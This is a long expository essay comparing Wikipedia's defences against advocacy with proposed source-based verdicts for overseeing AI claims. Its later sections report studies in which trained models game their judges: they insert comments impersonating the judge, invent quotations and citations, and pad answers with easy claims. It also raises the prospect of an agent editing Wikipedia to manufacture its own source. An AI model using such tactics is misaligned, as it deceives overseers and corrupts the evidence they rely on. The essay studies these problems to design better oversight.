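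*Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2014) compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles with Encyclopædia Britannica's articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more biased overall. The difference disappeared only in the most heavily revised quarter of the articles. Per word, the two encyclopedias were about equally biased, but Wikipedia's articles were longer and so contained more slanted phrases. Greenstein and Zhu explain that Wikipedia's editors often settle a dispute by adding the other side's view, whereas Britannica's editors had to fit each article into a fixed space.

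The index measures vocabulary, not accuracy. An article on the civil rights movement will contain "civil rights" however fair it is, and Britannica may itself be slanted. Still, the index provides no evidence that an article will become neutral without many people working on it.

Who edits an article may matter. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of research published in a journal in 2019, examined about 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. It placed each editor between −1 (liberal) and +1 (conservative) according to how much text they had added to articles on American liberalism or conservatism. An article's polarisation was the variance of its editors' positions, which would be 0 if they all had the same position and 1 if half were at each extreme. Software graded each article's quality on Wikipedia's six-step scale.

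More polarised groups of editors produced better articles. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and by about 2 for social issues and science. But one unit is the whole possible range, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the model used these units directly, a rise of 0.04 would increase the odds of a higher grade for a political article by about 12% (19^0.04 ≈ 1.12).

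Behaviour on the talk pages may explain why a mix of editors from opposing sides might help. Polarised groups argued more but made fewer toxic comments, stayed closer to the disputed points, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Where one side was badly outnumbered, surveyed editors described bitter fights that often ended in bans.

These results have several weaknesses. People chose which articles to edit, so mixed groups may have attracted more cooperative people. Editors' positions correlated at only 0.35 with their stated party loyalties in a comparison of 28 people. The quality software picked exactly the right grade 63% of the time, and a high grade doesn't show that an article is neutral or true.

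### Editors who leave

An article can also become more moderate because the people with the strongest views stop editing it. According to *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, changes in who contributed explain 80% to 90% of the moderation in Wikipedia's articles on American politics. The rest came from people moderating their own contributions. Some contributors seem to have left because they encountered an extreme opponent.

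Steinsson found a larger version of this effect in the English edition's treatment of fringe ideas. He graded the introductions of 63 articles on subjects such as homeopathy, climate change and race for each year from 2001 to 2020. His five-step scale ran from text that treated a fringe view as normal to text that stated in Wikipedia's own voice that the view was wrong. Over the two decades, the articles moved towards the latter end, and none moved the other way.

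The neutrality rule had always been open to different readings. Steinsson argues that editors opposed to fringe ideas won several important early disputes, which gave them experience and influence. Their opponents became discouraged and left, adapted, or broke the rules and were banned. Each departure made the next dispute easier for the anti-fringe editors to win. He also tracked people who had voted in site-wide discussions and found that those on the pro-fringe side left at a higher rate.

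The sourcing rules changed along with the membership. Editors banned most uses of the Daily Mail in 2017 and deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years. Steinsson says that earlier attempts to restrict sources failed because other editors blocked them, and that many of those editors had left by 2017. If he is right, the source list can't be the original cause of Wikipedia's resistance to fringe ideas, since it exists partly because one side had already won the disputes among editors.

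The Signpost raises two objections to Steinsson's study. He counts supporters of conservatism in the pro-fringe camp, alongside supporters of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, with little justification. He also didn't publish his classification of individual editors, so other researchers can't check how many of those who left defended homeopathy and how many were simply conservatives.

### An edition that one camp captured

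An encyclopedia does not always become more accurate when one side of a dispute leaves. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They and their allies blocked or banned editors who objected, or reverted their changes.

The Wikimedia Foundation commissioned an investigation by an outside expert, a native speaker of the language who had studied organised disinformation for decades. The Signpost (2021) reports that the foundation began planning it in November 2020, while editors were discussing whether to ban Kubura, one of the Croatian editors. By then the problem was at least nine years old.

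Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill compared the Croatian and Serbian editions in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). The comparison is useful because editors of the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions could draw on many of the same sources, since the languages are so similar that a reader of one can largely follow the others. Wikipedia's core content rules also applied to all four editions, but only the Croatian one was captured.

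Bri and Bayer's (2024) research review, *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, highlights two weaknesses in the Croatian edition: positions of power were not open enough to other editors, and too few rules limited what administrators could do. Kharazian and colleagues also report that political divisions among Serbian editors helped protect their edition, although one might expect such divisions to cause more edit wars. This fits the findings of Shi and colleagues. But the study by Kharazian and colleagues was qualitative and included only one captured edition, and Croatia and Serbia differ in other ways that could have affected the result.

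A captured edition might look much like a successful one from the inside. One camp gained influence in both the English and Croatian editions, and many of its opponents left or were banned, but the English edition ended up closer to the scientific consensus. The conflict score would not distinguish the two, because an article has few mutual reverts when nobody is left to object. An auditor would have to read the articles and check their sources.

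Language editions also differ in how they use the shared rules. About 20% of comments in English deletion debates cite a policy, compared with less than 3% in German and Turkish ones. *Templates and sovereignty*, a 2025 study of five language editions, argues that small groups wrote many of the most important rules and then presented them as the community's consensus.

### A specialised subject

One camp can also dominate a single subject within a large edition. The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in 2023 that a group of committed editors had distorted the English edition's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland. Few English-speaking editors can read Polish sources, so a misleading citation could survive for a long time.

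The Arbitration Committee opened a case and, according to The Forward's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, barred two editors accused of distortion from writing about Polish-Jewish history during the Second World War. It also barred a third, who had tried to correct the distortions, for uncivil behaviour. Most members voted against banning one of the accused from the whole site, despite finding repeated violations. The committee did not decide which account of the history was right.

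But the committee did rule that manipulating sources is misconduct, according to Wikipedia's article on the committee. Arbitrators can therefore act on bad evidence without judging the history themselves. They can compare a source with the sentence that cites it and sanction an editor who repeatedly misrepresents the source.

The committee also tightened the limits on which sources editors could use in this area. The existing limits were already strict and evidently hadn't prevented the dispute, although some of the disputed text may have been written before they took effect.

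### Campaigns organised elsewhere

Some advocates recruit help outside Wikipedia, where other editors can't see the recruiting. In 2009 the committee voted 10 to 1 to block all internet addresses belonging to the Church of Scientology, after years of disputes over articles about the church. Wikimedia's terms of use require people who edit for pay to disclose it, but someone who hides the payment looks like a volunteer.

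Supporters of both sides in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict have run such campaigns. In early 2024 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee announced that one or more banned editors had been recruiting people since at least October 2023 to join discussions and make pro-Israel edits for them. The committee banned three editors over the campaign. In April 2025 it banned two more for misconduct connected with Tech for Palestine, a group that had a Wikipedia channel on the chat service Discord. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier on the channel, which the newspaper had published. Some editors called the decision slow and "toothless".

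The committee needed evidence about who had asked whom to do what. Checking citations would not have exposed either campaign, because an organised group can cite real sources accurately and still win disputes by outnumbering its opponents.

In January 2025, between these two cases, the committee closed a much larger one about the conflict and banned eight editors from the subject. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* lists repeated reverts, personal insults, misrepresenting sources and closing debates unilaterally among the offences, and explains that the bans were not a ruling on content.

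Critics of Wikipedia described the same decision differently. Pirate Wires' *Wikipedia Supreme Court Enforces Sweeping Ban on Pro-Hamas Edit Gang* (2025) counted six banned editors, all from a group of about 40 that it had earlier accused of coordinating against Israel. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) counted eight, including two pro-Israel editors. A reader of Pirate Wires could easily conclude that the committee had faulted only one side, when it had punished people on both.

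Wikipedia's editors had downgraded the Anti-Defamation League's rating as a source on the conflict in 2024. The League said that the banned editors included people who had led the campaign against it, and ADL (2025) called on Wikipedia to start undoing the harm they had done. A topic ban only keeps an editor away from the subject in future. It leaves in place the editor's existing text and any source ratings the editor helped to decide.

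The committee can also limit advocates without banning them. Only people with at least 500 edits and 30 days of activity may edit articles about the conflict. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) describes a further restriction that allows individual editors to make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days on the subject. Both rules make advocacy harder, but people can get around them with minor edits elsewhere. The Jerusalem Post reports that in the Tech for Palestine case, the committee accused editors of encouraging others to game the experience requirement.

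### What the resistance depends on

The sourcing rule alone cannot explain why Wikipedia resists advocacy, because the Croatian edition had the same core rule and was captured anyway. The rule may still be necessary, but all four sister editions had it, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it. The early English edition is a closer test, because its editors accepted weak sources and often gave fringe views equal standing. But it was also younger, with fewer articles, and its editors had less experience settling disputes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect either.

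The sourcing rule probably helps most by making other protections usable, since it gives opposing editors something they can argue about and arbitrators an offence they can recognise. Without people willing to enforce it fairly, one side can use the rule against the other. Researchers who analysed 5,414 editor profiles on contested subjects found that the winning camps cited policies more, banned more opponents and had more control over the references.

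Sanctions removed organised campaigners from the English edition, but they also removed honest critics from the Croatian one. The English edition has an advantage because its administrators answer to an elected committee and argue in front of a large and watchful community. Wikipedia doesn't generally check editors' identities. The nearest substitute is an account's record of past edits, which slows advocates down but doesn't reveal whom they work for.

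Mixed participation has the best statistical support, from Shi and colleagues, and the Serbian edition also supports it. Steinsson's results seem to conflict with this, because the English edition improved as it lost one of its camps. Both can be true if disagreement helps only while the participants accept some common standard of evidence. *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd* cautiously reaches a similar conclusion, that managers should let the most biased contributors leave if more moderate people can replace them. This advice is risky because someone has to decide which contributors are the most biased, and the Croatian administrators presumably also thought they were removing extremists.

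Wikipedia articles improve with time only when other people are watching. Political articles came into line with Britannica's after many revisions, but nine years of editing did not fix the Croatian edition.

Researchers could try to separate these influences by studying topics on which the committee has imposed stricter source rules. They could check a random sample of citations from before and after each change, and compare them with citations on similar topics where the rules stayed the same. They would need cases where the committee changed the source rules without also banning anyone.

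### What an AI procedure would have to supply

Many of Wikipedia's protections work because advocacy is tiring and making 500 edits is a nuisance. An AI system could outlast any human opponent, and its operator could prepare thousands of experienced accounts in advance. An AI procedure should therefore apply its limits to the operator and count all copies of a model as one participant. The procedure described earlier also limits turns and the reopening of cases, which would help prevent a system from winning by exhausting its opponents.

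The procedure would need its own equivalent of arbitration. One quotation out of context may be an honest mistake, but no single judge would see a pattern of a hundred spread across different cases. A separate panel should keep a record of misquotations across cases and decide on penalties. Banning a model would achieve little if its developer could enter a new version the next month, so the penalty has to affect the developer, for example by making it pay for a person to check every citation.

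Editors with opposing views come to Wikipedia on their own, because they care about a subject and want to argue about it. An organisation that oversees AI systems would have to recruit judges with different views and keep them. It should publish how many judges leave and which side they usually took, since a steady loss of dissenters can be an early sign of capture. Judges who are outvoted should be able to send the disputed passages to someone outside the panel.

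Outside auditors would also need to review cases that nobody has appealed, because a captured panel may receive few complaints. They must be able to read the sources in the original language and have the power to remove judges, but they should take no part in ordinary cases. The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation in Croatia shows that such a review is useful and that waiting for a scandal before starting one does harm.

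Wikipedia's process would be hard to make fast enough for overseeing AI. Wikipedia can spend months on a dispute because an imperfect article usually does limited harm in the meantime, but a supervisor may have to decide within hours whether to act on an AI system's claim. Treating a disputed claim as "not established" until the panel rules would keep false claims out, but it would also delay true warnings. The supervisor could respond to a warning of serious danger by immediately taking easy, reversible precautions, such as pausing a deployment, while the panel examines the sources.

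## Training AI systems on source-based verdicts

Besides deciding what happens to a single claim, verdicts can be used to train the AI system that makes the claims, by rewarding the answers that the judge accepts. This makes the judge's mistakes much more harmful. If a judge wrongly accepts a few unsupported claims at random, the damage is limited. But training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so it will produce more of the kinds of unsupported claims that the judge accepts. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend it or know anything about the judge.

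Small errors add up quickly when a system can make many attempts. HallOumi, the support checker in the health audit described earlier, accepted 3 of the 33 statements that people had rejected. Suppose a system writes 16 versions of an unsupported claim and each has an independent 3-in-33 chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (30/33)¹⁶, or 78%. The true figure is probably lower because real versions would resemble each other, but training uses far more than 16 attempts and the system keeps what it learns from them.

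A system is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the reward comes from a judge, this is called judge hacking. The AI writers on Community Notes already have a mild incentive to do this, since X lets them write more notes if raters liked their earlier ones.

### The training loop

Training on source-based verdicts repeats five steps.

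1. The system receives a question, searches for sources and writes several answers with citations.
2. Software checks that the citations lead to real documents and that any quotations match.
3. A judge rates how well the cited passages support each claim. The judge may be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a model that has learned to predict people's ratings.
4. A formula combines the ratings into one number, the reward.
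5. The training algorithm adjusts the system so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

In step 5, a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) compares answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − m) ÷ s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts two of eight answers, giving them 1 and the others 0, the accepted answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. An answer that passed only because the judge made a mistake gets the same +1.73 as a sound one.

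The formula in step 4 can create loopholes of its own. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research agents, a language model gives each cited claim 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. An uncited claim gets 1 if the model decides that it needs no citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) computes its citation reward as

R = 0.6F + 0.4S

where F measures the quality of the citations and S their structure. An answer with perfectly structured citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* also count a statement as fully supported when the passage backs "most information" in it, so a system could learn to add one unsupported detail to each well-sourced sentence.

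### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI built an early system of this kind, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), by giving the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples of people answering questions this way. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Their instructions were to favor relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy references, but training used only their overall preferences.

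The best version wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Training against the same reward model helped less than picking the best of 64, and doing both added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because training exploited the reward model's errors.

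DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), made support from the source a more explicit part of the judgement. The system backed each answer with one passage from a page found by Google, and software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters decided whether each answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 of these comparisons. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

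| Method | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Training on the reward | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, then picking the highest-scoring answer | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Training on the reward, then picking the highest-scoring answer | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 125 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The reward clearly improved support as the raters judged it. But the raters and the reward model had only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so neither could detect a passage quoted out of context.

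Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a true answer would have been hard to support with a quote. Menick and colleagues concluded that citation can be only one part of making a system truthful.

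WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite, by contrast, used whatever Google returned. The models and rating procedures also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that rules on admissible sources improve what a system learns.

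### What systems learn from newer rewards

More recent methods reward citations or factual accuracy directly. *MCite-RL* (2026) reports that without a citation reward, citation precision rose slightly during training and soon levelled off, and that adding the reward brought further gains. Training on accurate answers therefore doesn't automatically produce accurate citations. Such rewards can also encourage unintended behavior, which is a harder problem.

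A system can score better by filling its answers with claims that are easy to support. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the paper treats the result as reward hacking. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed this. Precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the answers contained 23% more detail and beat the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. With much more weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons.

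Nobody seems to have measured how far a reward for citations alone pushes a system towards trivial claims, but *DR Tulu*'s scoring suggests how it could happen. Suppose an answer makes one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so its average score is 0.5. Adding three obvious statements that need no citation would raise the average to 0.8, even though the unsupported claim remains.

There is better evidence that rewards can encourage excess citation. *Search Arena* (2025) examined people's preferences between answers from AI search tools. Supporting citations had an estimated effect of 0.29 on preference, and irrelevant ones 0.27. A system trained on those preferences would be rewarded almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

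Some models also invent citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated chance of an answer containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Across all questions, asking the post-trained models for at least two citations raised the chance from 34% to 74%, while asking only for a longer answer raised it to 45%. A simple evaluator that looked at the surface features of citations, without checking that the works existed, preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time.

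These results don't prove that rewards cause the fabrication. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, when the models imitate example answers and receive no reward. The raw models also rarely cited anything, which kept their rate low. Naboulsi accepts that the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Software that looks up each work would catch most invented citations, so a system trained under the procedure described earlier would be more likely to cite real documents that don't fully support its claims.

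The risk that AI systems will learn to choose convenient sources is still mostly a prediction. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards references that raters find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They also pointed out that a system able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own reference, and that training would reinforce this if the system ever did it by chance. WebGPT couldn't do this because its browser could only search and follow links, but many current agents can. A simple precaution is to accept only copies of sources saved before training began.

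A system could also learn to say nothing where sources are thin. In an extreme case, described in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded a small model for giving longer answers to yes-or-no legal questions, with more citations and more legal jargon. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61, but the share of responses that gave a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Part of the cause was a length limit, which cut off longer answers before they reached the verdict, which the model was supposed to put last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how far the model had also learned to avoid committing itself.

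Their reward was much cruder than a source-based verdict, but a strict judge could create a similar incentive. If a system loses points for unsupported claims but not for silence, it scores best by avoiding subjects that little has been published about. Those are often the subjects a supervisor most needs to be warned about, such as a new drug or an unfamiliar fault in an AI system.

### Debate as a training method

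Debate adds an opponent that earns a reward for exposing the claimant's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prevents judge hacking during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results.

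Alice solved a problem and Bob criticised her solution. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and each player's score was their share of the votes, so if six votes favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison condition, Alice worked alone and the judge saw only her solution.

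Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The score is more informative than accuracy, because a judge that accepts nearly everything would look about 70% accurate if 70% of the solutions were right.

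Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and her own accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. With an opponent, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice kept her accuracy. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without an opponent and training on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

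Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, and hacking set in faster. Letting Alice reply to Bob made the weak judge more reliable and brought Alice's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

Bob also learned to hack the judge. Without a word limit, his criticisms grew long and he won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 50–150 words. Against the weak judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Software that checks quotations would stop this, which is one reason to expect debate training to work better with verified sources, although Bob could still misrepresent a real quotation. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict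 the players. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which answers became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections.

### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate could also supply more accurate verdicts to train on. Elasky and colleagues tested this in the programming and logic experiments described earlier, where nothing was hidden from the judge. In the three model pairings where an opponent helped, it raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This pattern is useful for training because accepting a wrong solution teaches the system to repeat the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

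Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case in which debate succeeded. A program had to build a tree of n points with a required total, s, but its test for impossible totals was too weak. The judge checked a few examples and accepted the program. The opponent then pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1, so a request with n = 3 and s = 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that example and changed its verdict. In a case where debate failed, the opponent correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge rejected the objection on the basis of a special case that was not in the code. Ordinary software could have searched the code for that special case, just as it can search a source for a quotation.

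Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, which seems to contradict the other study. But their models had not trained against the judge, and they left open whether replies would help in training. In the other study, Bob had learned to bluff, which leaves more to correct in a reply. It is sensible to allow one reply whenever the judge is weak or the opponent has trained to win.

Neither study tested source-based verdicts, since their judges ruled on whether a solution was correct and nobody cited a source. Kenton and colleagues mention a closer, earlier study, in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the hidden-story questions. In those questions, an answer is true whenever the story supports it, which is the limit discussed earlier. It therefore remains untested whether debate prevents a system from learning to cite one-sided evidence.

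### Comparing the remedies

An opponent rewarded for finding contrary sources is the most direct remedy for one-sided citation, because it can bring in what the system left out. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggested one. Kenton and colleagues' results indicate that the opponent has to keep learning alongside the system, since a fixed critic did no better than having none. But an opponent rewarded whenever the system loses also gains from defeating true claims. A developer could reward it only when a separate check confirms that its source is admissible and conflicts with the claim. This would take more resources, and the opponent might then look for errors in the check.

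Penalties for omission work best when someone already knows what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a list of facts for each question before training. It also penalizes excessive length, since the easiest way to avoid omissions is to include everything. In the mammography case, the list would include the confidence interval, so an answer that gave only the 12% would lose points. But nobody can write a complete list for a question at the edge of human knowledge, and an AI-written list might have the same gaps as the system being trained.

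Giving a system credit for saying that nothing is established discourages bluffing, but it is hard to decide how much credit to give. Suppose a supported claim earns 1, an unsupported one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. In theory, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. *KARL* (2026) finds that in practice, fixed rewards like these can make a model always abstain. On a hard question, every response in a group may be either wrong or an abstention, so only the abstentions get a positive advantage. Once the whole group abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *KARL* avoids this by first training the model to find out what it can answer, and only then adjusting when it should abstain.

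*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the full reward both for a correct answer and for an honest statement of uncertainty. A model could earn the maximum by never answering, but the training also discourages large changes in its behaviour. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in one test of factual knowledge and 27.5% in a science test, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards a refusal only when a question is known to be unanswerable. In disputes about sources, a verdict of "not established" could similarly earn credit only if the opponent had also searched and found no admissible support.

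Random human audits are the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on another AI system behaving well, but they are a poor deterrent. Suppose an unsupported citation earns a reward of 1 when it gets past the judge, people audit 2% of answers, and they catch 80% of the bad answers they audit. The expected reward from cheating is then negative only if the penalty exceeds 1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or 62.5. Penalties this rare and large would probably make training unstable, and a good answer flagged by mistake would receive the same penalty as a bad one.

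Audits are more useful for detecting judge hacking. If auditors check 400 accepted answers at each stage of training and find that 80% hold up, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the judge's acceptance rate rises while the share that holds up under audit falls, the developer should stop training. The developer should never use the audit results as rewards, because training would then favour answers that fool the auditors too.

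## What a supported verdict says about the truth

Even a judge who is never wrong about whether a source supports a claim will accept some false claims, because some published sources are wrong. The confidence a "supported" verdict deserves depends on what share of all the claims judged are true and how easy it is to find a source that supports a false one.

### How often an accepted claim is true

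Let b be the share of claims that are true before anyone judges them, t the share of true claims that pass, and f the share of false claims that pass. The chance that an accepted claim is true is

bt ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and the judge accepts 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones. The judge then accepts 72 true claims and 3 false ones, so 96% of the 75 accepted claims are true.

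Now suppose the system has learned to choose falsehoods that have a source, and 60% of its false claims pass. The judge accepts 84 claims, 12 of them false. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 75% to 84% and might conclude that the system had improved.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
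| 80 of 100 claims true, ordinary errors | 72 | 3 | 96% |
| 80 of 100 claims true, falsehoods chosen for their sources | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| 20 of 100 claims true, ordinary errors | 18 | 12 | 60% |

The last row has the same judge as the first, but the system is usually wrong, as it might be on a very hard subject. A judge's record on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to what its verdicts mean on hard ones.

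False claims pass for two reasons. Sometimes the judge thinks a source supports a claim when it doesn't, and better checking reduces these mistakes. Other times the source does support the claim but is wrong, and then only the rules on admissible sources and the opponent's contrary evidence can help.

### When several sources count as one

One safeguard is to ask for more than one source. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires multiple high-quality sources for exceptional claims, such as those that contradict the prevailing view among scientists. Extra sources provide less assurance if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

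With 80 true claims and 20 false ones, the odds that a claim is true start at 4 to 1. Suppose a newspaper would report a given claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false. One report then multiplies the odds by 6, to 24 to 1. Reports from three newspapers that investigated separately multiply the starting odds by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, to 864 to 1. If two of the newspapers copied the first, the odds stay at 24 to 1.

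Copying is fairly easy to spot, but sources can also share a dataset, a method or an assumption. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short note by a student working independently, considers pieces of evidence that all fail together because of one blind spot. A majority vote among them is wrong exactly as often as any one of them, however many there are. Weaker links also matter. By a standard statistical formula, n sources whose errors have a correlation of r are worth about

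n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. If r is 0.2, even a thousand sources are worth fewer than five. Checking each source separately won't reveal the problem, because each one looks as reliable as an independent source would.

The claimant's freedom to search weakens the evidence further. If each of 30 independent sources on a subject has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A claimant that finds one supporting source among the 30 has therefore given almost no evidence that the claim is true. The same source would be much better evidence if someone had picked it at random.

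### The dispute over "verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia's editors have long disagreed about what to do when a source is wrong. They adopted the phrase "verifiability, not truth" to keep personal conviction out of articles. *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by editors, explains that the phrase meant they could not add a view just because they believed it, or remove a source's view just because they disagreed with it. A statement needed a source to be included, but having one did not guarantee inclusion.

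Many people took the phrase to mean that Wikipedia didn't care about truth. In October 2011 editors debated a new wording, and Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* records some of their comments. One supporter of the change had always understood the phrase, but said that other editors were misreading it or using it to argue against the policy's purpose. Another called the phrase "the single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia". The eventual rewording changed the emphasis more than the rule. Both the older policy, as quoted in The Wikipedian, and the later one state that verifiability does not guarantee inclusion.

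Some editors want more than a change of emphasis. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, another essay, holds that editors must keep out a known falsehood even if five reliable sources repeat it. Reliable sources often repeat a falsehood when newspapers publish an early account that later reports correct. *Verifiability, and truth* asks editors to look up a source's own sources and search for opposing ones before relying on it.

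It is hard to decide who "knows" that a statement is false, because every side in an edit war thinks it does. The rule exists to exclude that kind of certainty. When John Siracusa suggested that editors could remove a sourced statement once someone had proved it false, The Wikipedian mocked the idea that people would then stop arguing about what is true. Even *Verifiability, and truth* admits that people's opinions affect what they take to be true, and that relying on third parties spares editors many fights.

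But relying on third parties can also keep a correction out. The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012) describes how the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse, who had written two books on the Haymarket riot of 1886, tried to correct a long-standing claim in Wikipedia's article. He cited trial testimony and one of his own peer-reviewed papers. Another editor rejected the change under the rule on undue weight and told him not to delete what most sources supported. Simson Garfinkel had made a similar criticism four years earlier, writing that "on Wikipedia, truth is received truth" in an essay quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Privilege of Being Wrong* (2008).

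The editor's decision was still reasonable for someone who couldn't assess the testimony, because a crank with two books would have made much the same request as a historian with a real discovery. The drawback is that Wikipedia has to wait for other historians to accept the discovery.

The two camps can compromise by letting editors use their own judgement to exclude a claim but never to add one. An AI supervisor could likewise be allowed to refuse a supported claim. In the example where 12 of 84 accepted claims were false, suppose the supervisor refused 6 of the false claims and 6 true ones. Then 66 of the remaining 72 would be true, or 92%. Supervisors would be tempted to refuse claims they dislike, so they should have to give a reason that others can challenge. Similarly, once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, Wikipedia's policy requires anyone who removes the material to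 name a specific problem with it.

### Claims that no source can settle

Messer-Kruse had old documents to cite, but when an AI system makes a new discovery, the only document that supports it may be the system's own report. A strict judge then has to answer "not established", even if the discovery is real and urgent.

Other knowledge is never put into a statement that someone could quote. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned by generalising from data. An experienced radiologist may recognise a cancer without being able to explain how. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In the worst case, predicting these shapes is too hard for any known method, so AlphaFold probably works because it has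 learned regularities in natural proteins. No published passage could support its prediction for a protein that nobody has studied.

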